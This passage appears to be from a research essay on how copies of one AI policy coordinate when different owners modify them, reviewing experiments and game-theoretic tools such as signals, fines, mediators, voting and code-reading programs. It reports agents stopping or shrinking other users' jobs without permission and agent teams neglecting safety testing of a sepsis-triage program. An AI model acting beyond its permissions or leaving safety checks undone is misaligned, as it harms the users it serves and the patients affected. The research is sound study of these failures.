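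Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, so they completed about six of a possible eight jobs. The fifth favoured B, the smaller server, and completed fewer than five. Each agent had instructions to complete its own job, so the agents did not share a single payoff. But if the other eight agents all choose A, an owner who sends their agent to B raises its chance of success from two thirds to 100% and the group's total from six jobs to seven. If all nine owners make that change, the group completes only two jobs.

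The researchers then gave each agent a number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. Groups of GPT-6.1 Sol agents completed 7.25 jobs on average when their numbers differed and 5.1 when their numbers were the same, compared with 6 when they had no numbers. The agents chose A about equally often whether their numbers differed or matched, so the difference came from how their choices combined. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also did best with different numbers, but the numbers had little effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. The random numbers that Patil and colleagues gave to robots sharing a policy work the same way.

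### Helpful instructions that backfire

An owner's helpful-sounding instruction can improve results with one model and worsen them with another. In the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use server B and let the others choose freely. Completed jobs rose from 6 to 7.3 with Claude Haiku 5.5 but fell from 6.3 to 5.3 with GPT-6 Luna, because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also went to B. A fuller rule that sent everyone else to A raised the total to about 7.5 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which followed it exactly. The researchers had predicted that this rule would help GPT-6 Luna, but it did not.

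An instruction can also improve one kind of teamwork and damage another. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model try to collect eight targets in at most ten steps without communicating. The team succeeded only if it collected all eight, so both copies shared the same goal. In one version, a target counted only if exactly one copy chose it. In the other, it counted only if both copies chose it in the same step.

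Calling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" was not enough to make them choose differently. In a test with the randomness turned off, they never completed the version that required different choices. Each time they made the same choice, they both revised it in the same way and matched again.

The researchers also compared several ways of telling the copies how to reason:

| Instruction to both copies | Success when they must split up | Success when they must choose together |
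|---|---|---|
| Take the most useful action | 41% | 97% |
| Predict the other copy and respond | 73% | 87% |
| Predict and respond, with notes on roles and task | 89% | 69% |
| Work out a division of labour from roles and task | 99% | 100% |

Asking the copies to predict each other made them better at splitting up but worse at meeting, and the extra notes widened this gap. An owner who tested the notes only on jobs that have to be divided would see a clear improvement and miss the harm to jobs that need both copies at once.

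The last instruction worked in both versions because each copy could derive the same plan from the scene and then use its label to find its part. So a label helps when the copies also know how to use it to divide the work.

These experiments changed what the models read, not their weights. Fine-tuning, or training a copy further on examples its owner chooses, could cause similar problems that are harder to see. Training for one task can change behaviour in others, and other users may rely on the old behaviour. For instance, an owner who trains an agent to finish jobs faster might also make it less likely to wait for a teammate's reply. The owner would see the faster work, but the team would have to deal with the problems this caused.

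### Copies that know how similar they are

Copies can sometimes cooperate because they expect each other to reason alike. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tests this with nine models, mainly in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each prompt included a score from 0% to 100% for how similarly the two players reasoned and reached decisions.

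Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. Of the other three, GPT 5.4 mini always defected and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at a score of 100%.

The paper explains the main pattern with a *similarity equilibrium*. Suppose all players follow a strategy *s*, and player *i* considers switching to *s*′. Player *i* expects each other player *j* to make the same switch with probability *b*ᵢⱼ and otherwise to keep *s*. The shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no player expects to gain from any such switch:

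*u*ᵢ(*s*, …, *s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*′, the others' expected mix of *s* and *s*′).

If every *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If every *b* is 1, all players switch together, so only the best shared strategy is an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who stops cooperating expects to get 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise, which averages 3 − 2*b*. Cooperation earns 2, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when *b* is at least 1/2.

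In these terms, the earlier result about the beliefs of Auto's owner means that when two interchangeable players always receive the same payoff, their best shared strategy is a similarity equilibrium for every value of *b*.

This doesn't carry over to three players. Take the earlier game in which three players each choose 0 or 1, but raise the payoff when exactly two choose 1 from 1 to 1.1. The payoff is still −1 if one player or all three choose 1, and the best shared strategy is still always to choose 0, which earns 0. Suppose one user thinks each of the others is 50% likely to copy a switch to 1, independently of each other. There is a 50% chance that exactly one of them copies it, which gives 1.1, and a 50% chance that neither or both do, which gives −1. The user therefore expects 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1, or 0.05, from switching. With three or more users, beliefs about similarity can give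 a user a reason to abandon the best shared strategy even when everyone receives the same payoff.

We can still reasonably infer that users' changes threaten similarity-based cooperation mainly when interests conflict, although the paper does not test this. Suppose changes to two copies lower *b* from 0.7 to 0.4. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then no longer an equilibrium, but two users with a common payoff can keep their best shared strategy. When interests conflict, a user also has an incentive to make one copy defect while the other still expects cooperation, because this raises that user's payoff from 2 to 3, whereas users with a common payoff gain nothing by it.

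All five games in the experiments involved partly conflicting interests, so they do not test the common-payoff result directly. They do show that a similarity score can mislead models, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated at high scores when the prompt said the score came from random coin tosses or dice rolls. If models cooperate even on a random score, an outdated score computed before an owner changed a copy could also keep the other copies cooperating.

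### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Separate agents may do worse than a single agent even when every request is easy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four settings. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and groups of friends or travellers shared an order or a booking. Each user had their own goal and the shared resource could not satisfy everyone, so the users did not share a common payoff.

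The table gives the average results for two models in three of the settings, as percentages of the best achievable outcome. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Claude Opus 5: one agent for all | Claude Opus 5: one per user | Claude Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Claude Sonnet 5: one per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
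| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a particular request, such as to eat early because of medication. A single agent for the whole group honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had often committed to the order before reading the request. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of the failed Claude Opus 5 cases, compared with 46% for rerunning them unchanged.

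The causes varied by setting. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher in total. Users who cared only about the total might welcome the interference, but here each user wanted their own jobs done.

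This comparison changes both who owns the agents and what each agent can see, because a single agent sees every request at once, while separate agents have to pass information on. Missing information was not always the problem, though, since in most cases where Claude Opus 5 failed to book an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, some agent had all the facts by the end.

Instructions could also help several agents outperform one. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, to act on facts that came from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% with Claude Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Claude Sonnet 5. Both results were higher than a single agent had achieved without those instructions. In the computing budget task, the researchers added an agent to direct the others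 and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams of four and eight then did better than a single agent.

### A shared goal that no copy takes on

Copies can neglect a goal even when they all share it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers all running the same model. The first task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up for lower costs.

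The agents had the same two goals and no conflicting instructions, so this experiment is closer to a common-payoff game than *Worse Together* is. But the payoffs were not fully common, because the researchers never set a single payoff that weighed safety against cost. The agents also worked for one operator, not separate users.

Programs written by teams usually caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, 35 or 36 points with two versions of Claude Opus, and 5 points or less with two less capable models. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from how safely one copy behaves, or from how the team did on another task.

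Srinivasan and colleagues traced much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they found it missed sick patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points. This is a statistical association, and it was weaker for the recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

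Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points on average, but the effect varied across models. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most reliable results.

By contrast, telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close the gap. Here, giving one copy a different role worked better than making the same change to all copies.

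## Mechanisms for limiting or coordinating users' changes

Emmons and colleagues show when changes to copies can help or harm a fleet, but they propose no mechanism for preventing or coordinating those changes. Most available tools come from other fields. Economists have studied pay schemes and voting rules for organisations, and game theorists have studied signals, binding promises and trusted go-betweens, usually for players whose interests conflict. Owners who share a payoff need less persuading, so some of these tools help them much more than others.

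### Five ways to run two taxis

Two taxis that toss fair coins earn 1.5 on average but could earn 2. The table compares five ways, none involving payments, to deal with owners who might replace the coins.

| Tool | Daily payoff | Effect of one owner's change | Main cost | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock both copies | 1.5 | None, because the company blocks it | Gives up 0.5 a day | Enforcement and trust in the company |
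| Assign jobs by serial number | 2 | Loses 1 | Each taxi always has the same job | Taxis with different, known numbers |
| Send each taxi a job every day | 2 | Loses 1 | A new signal every day | A trusted sender that can tell the taxis apart |
| Announce changes in turn | 2 once both owners have made a change | The first gains nothing and the second adds 0.5 | Waiting | Owners who can see each other's changes |
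| Split by trial and error | 2 after one lost round on average | Loses 2 in total, on average | Clashes at the start | The same partner every day, and memory |

Locking prevents the worst result, in which both owners choose the same fixed destination and the fleet earns 1. A company can keep a policy's weights on its own servers, or build machines that run only software the company has digitally signed. Neither step stops an owner from changing the settings, the prompt or the information that a copy receives. Locking also prevents useful changes, such as the one that would have added 0.12 when training left both taxis driving home 60% of the time.

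Locking gives up 0.5 because the locked policy has no inputs and no memory. Suppose the company instead gives both taxis a slightly more complex policy. Each taxi tosses a coin on the first day, keeps its destination if the two split up, and tosses again if they clash. Tewolde and colleagues describe a similar rule for a game in which the players have to match. The taxis have an even chance of splitting up each day until they do, so they clash on one day on average. The company could lock this policy and lose almost nothing, since the taxis would earn about 59 over 30 days, compared with 45 if they tossed a coin every day.

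The rule works only if the same taxis keep meeting. If chance pairs them differently each day, yesterday's split doesn't predict what today's partner will do. The rule is also easy to disrupt. If one owner breaks a settled split for a day, the fleet loses 1 that day and, on average, another 1 while the taxis find a new split.

Assigning jobs by serial number avoids this delay, and a policy can carry out the assignments if it takes an identifier as input. Since 2 is the highest payoff in the table, no group of owners can improve on the arrangement. Making one of the language-model programmers the safety lead similarly gives one copy a named job. The drawback is unequal treatment, because one owner's taxi always goes to work and the other's always goes home.

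The company's server can remove the inequality between the owners by tossing a coin each evening to decide which taxi to send home and which to send to work. Each owner's taxi then does each job half the time. The server has to send the two taxis different messages, because copies with the same policy will respond in the same way if both receive only the word "heads" and nothing else distinguishes them.

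The company also has to decide what a taxi does when the signal fails. A coin toss is a good choice, because the fleet then earns 1.5 that day whether one taxi or both have lost the signal. If taxis that lost the signal drove home instead, the fleet would earn only 1 when both lost it.

Owners can take turns announcing changes without a server, using only a public list of changes and a rule that one owner acts at a time. If all owners receive exactly the same payoff and each makes only changes that raise their own, every change raises everyone's payoff. However, this process can stop short of the best outcome. The ten robots that earn 1 by all choosing the same action would never reach 1.1 this way, because the first change cuts the payoff to zero. Taking turns is also risky when payoffs only nearly match. In the service-quality game, the two agents went from 9 each to 2 by undercutting each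 other in turn.

### Shared labels and signals

Copies that have to act alike need less help than the taxis, which have to act differently, but they still need a way to settle on the same choice. Tewolde and colleagues give an example in which two players each pick a colour without talking. If they pick the same colour, each gets 12 for yellow, blue or green and 10 for red. If they pick different colours, they get nothing.

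Suppose the players cannot tell the three better colours apart. If they pick among the three at random, they match a third of the time and earn 4 on average. Their best choice is red, the only colour that stands out, which earns them 10. A single message to both players, naming one of the three better colours, is enough to raise this to 12.

Tiny differences between the payoffs, such as 11.9, 12 and 12.1 for the three colours, may not be enough to make both players choose the colour with the highest payoff. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Eric van Damme that even slight uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red instead.

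Players who meet repeatedly can find a match without a signal. After a mismatch, each keeps its own colour or takes the other's, with equal probability. They mismatch 4/3 times on average, and so lose 16 points compared with matching from the start. They would lose 2 points a round by always picking red, so trial and error earns more in total if they play at least eight rounds.

Real colours have names, and names can serve as a signal. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, worked out when such labels help. In their example, four players sit around a table with four objects, and each gets $12 if they all choose the same one. If the objects look alike, the players succeed once in 64 attempts on average. If one object has a different shape, they can all choose that one, even if they have never seen either shape before.

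Matching is harder when there are two objects of each shape, because the players can then use the shapes only if they agree on which shape comes first. Two players who agree will match half the time by choosing at random between the two objects of that shape, while two who don't agree will match a quarter of the time.

Copies of one policy have an advantage in coordinating by label because they usually rank labels in the same way, but an owner can accidentally destroy this advantage. Suppose both copies always choose the colour whose name comes first alphabetically, and one owner translates the names into another language. The copies may then choose different colours and earn nothing, although their policies are still identical. A developer who relies on labels therefore has to protect them as well as the weights.

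### Fines and bonuses

A company can also fine owners for changing their taxis. While Mobile tosses a fair coin, Auto's owner gains nothing by changing Auto, so any fine deters that owner from making the change alone. When each owner slightly preferred driving to work, both modified their taxis to gain 0.01, and the fleet's takings fell from 1.5 to 1. A fine of just 0.02 a day for each modified taxi would have kept both taxis tossing coins.

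If the two owners agree on separate jobs, each gains 0.5. Only a fine above 0.5 per owner would stop them, and the company has no reason to set one because their change helps everyone. A fine between 0 and 0.5 discourages pointless changes but keeps agreed ones worthwhile. With a fine of 0.1, an owner who changes first can expect to gain if the other is more than 20% likely to respond by choosing the opposite job. The fine should not be much higher, since 0.15 would have prevented the repair that added 0.12.

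Bonuses for good results help less. Suppose the company pays each owner an extra 10 whenever the taxis split. If both taxis choose by coin flip, each owner now earns 6.5 on average. Neither owner can raise this alone, because Mobile's coin makes a split equally likely wherever Auto goes. Both owners already wanted a split. Their difficulty is deciding which taxi goes where, and the bonus is the same either way.

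Groves compared several ways to pay employees so that they act as a team. One is to pay a wage only to those who do their assigned job, but the head of the organisation then has to know what everyone did and should have done. Sharing profits is easier because the head needs to know only the total profit, but everyone then bears part of the loss when one person makes a mistake.

The taxi owners already have a profit-sharing scheme, since they split the takings. This arrangement gives them a reason to keep to separate jobs once they have them, but neither owner gains by being the first to abandon the coin toss.

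Groves's main result concerns organisations whose units keep their own profits and report what they know to the head. Each manager receives the unit's own profit plus whatever the head expects the other units to earn, minus a fixed charge. Suppose two owners each care only about their own household robot, and a resource is worth 6 to one robot and 4 to the other. The second owner could get the resource by claiming that it is worth 7. Under Groves's rule, that owner would then receive 4 from using it and nothing for the other robot. An honest report would bring the second owner 6, the resource's value to the other robot, so that owner does better by reporting honestly.

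The rule effectively gives every manager the whole organisation's payoff, which owners with a common payoff already have, so it is most useful where owners' interests differ. Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes found in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* that communication improved coordination under profit sharing, but that participants under the Groves mechanism used it to collude, which raised the cost of paying them. Owners who already share a payoff would probably benefit more from a way to talk to each other than from a more sophisticated pay scheme.

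### Promises that the company rarely has to keep

Payments can settle who goes where if they differ between owners. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies an outside party that can influence a game only by promising players extra money that depends on what they do. The party can't change the rules, forbid any action or collect fines.

In one example, two agents each choose between a fast machine, worth 6 to an agent that uses it alone, and a slow machine, worth 4. If both choose the same machine, each gets half its value. An outside party promises to pay the first agent 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. These promises make the fast machine the better choice for the first agent and the slow machine the better choice for the second, whatever the other agent does. The agents therefore choose different machines, and the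 outside party pays nothing.

The same method works for the taxis. The company promises to pay Auto's owner *x* if both taxis drive home, and Mobile's owner *x* if both drive to work. If *x* is above 1, Auto should always drive home and Mobile should always drive to work. The fleet then earns 2, and the company owes neither payment because the taxis go to different places.

Promising too much would let the owners profit from collusion. If both taxis drive home, each owner loses 1 in takings, but Auto's owner collects *x*. When *x* is above 2, the two owners can arrange this clash and divide the profit. A promise between 1 and 2 is large enough to separate the taxis and too small to make collusion profitable, though the company would still have to pay if a breakdown left both taxis at home. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave both collusion and such faults for future work.

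Monderer and Tennenholtz also give a formula for the cheapest way to make players follow a given deterministic profile *z*:

*k*(*z*) = Σᵢ max[*U*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *z*₋ᵢ) − *U*ᵢ(*z*)],

where *z*₋ᵢ lists the other players' actions in *z*, and the maximum is over all of player *i*'s actions *x*ᵢ. This is the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone. It would cost 2 to keep both taxis driving home, because each owner could gain 1 by switching. The cost is zero for any Nash equilibrium, so in a common-payoff game the best outcome is always free.

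Suppose the owners of the ten robots agree on which robot will choose *b*, and the company promises to pay 1.2 to every owner whose robot follows the plan when some other robot doesn't. Following the plan is now each owner's best choice whatever the others do, so all ten robots can switch at once and earn 1.1. But if one robot fails to switch, the team earns nothing and the company owes the other nine owners a total of 10.8.

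Promises like these have to name particular players. A company that wants to treat the taxi owners equally can assign the two jobs at random, tell each taxi its job, and promise to pay any owner whose taxi obeys when the other doesn't. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this method can produce any *correlated equilibrium*, a set of random recommendations that each player wants to follow if the others do, again at no cost. The company has to see where the taxis go, and the owners have to believe it would pay, but it doesn't need to inspect the taxis' software.

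Promises of this kind may fail when the right action depends on something that only the owner knows. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that such promises can work in certain auctions, even though only the bidders know what the goods are worth to them. But the same paper gives an example in which no promise is enough. A player has two actions, U and D, and the right one depends on the player's private information. In one case, the player will choose U only if the payment for U is at least 7 higher than the payment for D. In the other, the player will choose D only if the payment for D is at least 1 higher than the payment for U. The outside party sees only the action, so it has to promise the same payments in both cases and can't meet both conditions.

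The same difficulty arises when owners judge a shortcut. A reward for adding it encourages owners with bad evidence as well as those with good evidence, and a fine discourages both. The company could pay owners based on how well the shortcut turns out, but owners who share the takings already have that incentive.

### Payments between owners

Users can also pay each other. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* models a game in which each user decides in advance how much their agent will pay the others after each possible outcome. The agents then learn to play with these payments included.

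The paper's first example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both agents would learn to defect and earn 1/3 each. One user offers to pay the other slightly more than 1/3 each time the other's agent cooperates. That agent learns to cooperate, while the paying user's agent keeps defecting. The paying user gets almost 5/3, and the other gets slightly more than 1/3. The paper proves that in two-player games, the payments users settle on leave both of them at least as well off as before. But outsiders may lose. For example, in some auctions, bidders whose agents pay each other can leave the seller with almost nothing.

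The method gives taxi owners an honest alternative to entering false settings. When both taxis were stuck at the station, Auto's owner led Mobile to the airport by entering a false number. Auto's owner could instead promise to pay Mobile's owner 2.1 whenever Mobile goes to the airport and Auto does not. The airport is then always the better choice for Mobile, Auto's agent learns to go there too, and the payments stop once the taxis meet.

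Payments can also be safer than false payoffs when both owners try the same change. In the original taxi game, suppose Auto's owner offers Mobile's owner 1.1 whenever both taxis are at work. Mobile learns to drive to work, Auto learns to drive home, and the fleet earns 2. If Mobile's owner makes the same offer, the payments cancel out and the agents face the original game, in which they earn at least 1.5 on average in the long run. If both owners had entered the same false payoffs instead, they would earn 1. The terms of the payments matter, though, because if each owner offered 1.1 for driving to work regardless of where the other taxi went, both taxis would always drive to work.

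Players who can make binding offers can also use them for extortion. *Game Manipulators* (Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two players would normally get 10 each. The second player demands 3 from the first and threatens that, if the first player refuses, the second will pay them 2 every time they choose a particular action. The payment would tempt the first player into that action, the second player would respond to it, and the first would end up with 6. Handing over the 3 leaves the first player with 7, so complying is the better choice.

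Someone outside the game can make similar demands. In simulations, learning agents did not always respond as the theory predicts, which could leave a manipulator worse off than if it had made no offer. A company that lets its copies accept payments would still need rules about who may offer those payments.

### Mediators

Owners who trust a third party can let it choose for them. Game theorists call this third party a *mediator*. It acts only for owners who choose to use it, and it follows rules that everyone knows in advance.

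Suppose a mediator randomly assigns the two taxis to different jobs if both owners use it. If only one owner does, it chooses the job for that owner's taxi by a fair coin toss. The fleet earns 2 if both owners take part. If one leaves, the fleet earns 1.5 on average whatever the leaving owner's taxi does, which is 0.5 less. A daily signal would produce the same result, so a mediator adds little when both owners have exactly the same payoff.

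A mediator can do much more when payoffs only nearly match. In the service-quality game, two agents that each try to offer slightly lower quality than the other end up with payoffs of 2 each. A mediator could choose a quality of 7 for both agents if both owners use it, and 0 for the remaining agent if one owner leaves. If both owners stay, each gets 9, while an owner who leaves alone gets at most 2. No joint change could give both owners more than 9. But a copy that lost its connection to the mediator might look like one whose owner had left, and customers would then get the worst possible service.

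Mediators differ in how much they know about what the players are doing. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz found a natural class of mediators that can support fair and efficient outcomes that no coalition of players wants to leave. A developer can also train a mediator instead of writing its rules by hand. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained one alongside the agents it served. They rewarded the mediator for raising the agents' total payoff, subject to constraints that encouraged the agents to use it.

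Whoever runs the mediator gains a lot of influence, and in a fleet this would usually be the developer. Owners who don't want to rely on the developer may be able to coordinate by exchanging messages. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2019) studies when players can reach a mediator's outcome through non-binding talk alone, even when messages may arrive late. Two taxis could do this by sending each other random numbers and letting the one with the higher number drive home.

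### Group approval of changes

Under the principle of conformity, owners should not make a change if the group would probably object. A company can enforce this by releasing a change only after the owners have voted for it.

The result of a vote can depend on whether the proposal covers one taxi or both. If the taxi owners vote on a change to Auto alone, they have no reason to approve it, because the fleet earns 1.5 with or without it. They should both vote for a plan that sends Auto home and Mobile to work, because it raises the payoff to 2.

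Voting on doubtful changes brings back the problem of owners who do better to vote against their own evidence. Suppose 15 owners each test a shortcut, and good and bad shortcuts are equally common. A good shortcut passes each test 70% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. If the other 14 owners are evenly split, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 that the shortcut is good, even for an owner whose own test failed, so that owner should vote for it.

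Laslier and Weibull (2006) propose a slightly randomised majority rule in *Committee decisions*. The majority usually decides, but with a small probability one vote drawn at random does. An owner whose vote is drawn decides alone, so their own evidence is the best guide. In a large group, exact ties are so rare that even a small chance of being drawn outweighs any reason to vote strategically. They prove that with a suitable probability, honest voting becomes the only equilibrium. As the group grows, this probability can shrink towards zero, and so does the chance of a wrong decision.

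In the paper's three-voter example, a random vote has to decide about 3.6% of the time. Small groups can need a random vote much more often. The paper's formula gives about 25% for the 15 taxi owners, but less than 0.1% for 101 owners with the same tests. A company that has 15 owners and knows how accurate their tests are would do better to lower the threshold from eight votes to seven, which makes honest voting an equilibrium without a random draw.

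The randomised rule also assumes that evidence is right more than half the time, whether the change is good or bad. The lenient test fails this condition because bad shortcuts pass it 60% of the time, so it is right about them only 40% of the time. With 15 owners, a randomly chosen vote would have to decide more than 80% of the time to make honest voting worthwhile, which would remove almost all the benefit of voting.

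Laslier and Weibull found that members who care about their reputation have a reason to follow their evidence if people may later learn both how each member voted and which choice was right. In a large enough group, even a slight concern for reputation makes honest voting the only equilibrium. A company could therefore publish each owner's vote next to the results of the change. A poll before the vote is less dependable when owners disagree about which mistake is worse, because those with unusual views may misreport what they have seen.

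### Copies that read each other's code

All these arrangements depend on people or servers to coordinate the copies. A copy could also check for itself what the others will do. In a *program equilibrium*, a concept that Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, a program might cooperate only if the other program is equivalent to it. Two such programs cooperate, and neither player gains by submitting a selfish program instead.

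Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* why this idea has been hard to use. No general method can determine whether two programs always behave alike. Comparing their text is easy, but an owner could then end the cooperation just by renaming a variable. Neural networks are harder still, because one network can't learn much from a long list of another's weights.

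Lin and colleagues write each policy as ordinary source code. A language model reads the other agent's code, writes a policy in response, and revises that policy using the payoffs it earns and the errors it produces. They report that this method solved several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together on a grid.

Letting taxis read each other's code makes one owner's change useful immediately, even if the other owner does nothing. Code reading alone doesn't ensure that two identical taxis go to different places, because both read the same code. Suppose the company installs a policy that sends a taxi wherever the other taxi isn't going if the other has a fixed destination, and otherwise tosses a coin. Two unmodified taxis earn 1.5 on average. If Auto's owner makes Auto always drive home, Mobile reads this and drives to work, and the fleet earns 2.

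If both owners make their taxis always drive home, neither taxi responds to the other and the fleet earns 1. The company could reduce this risk by adding a random number to each copy's readable code, so that unmodified taxis can compare numbers and split from the start. Their owners would then have no reason to change them to increase earnings. Each taxi would still need proof that the code it reads is the code the other taxi is running, because a copy that retrains after showing its code may no longer behave as the code describes.
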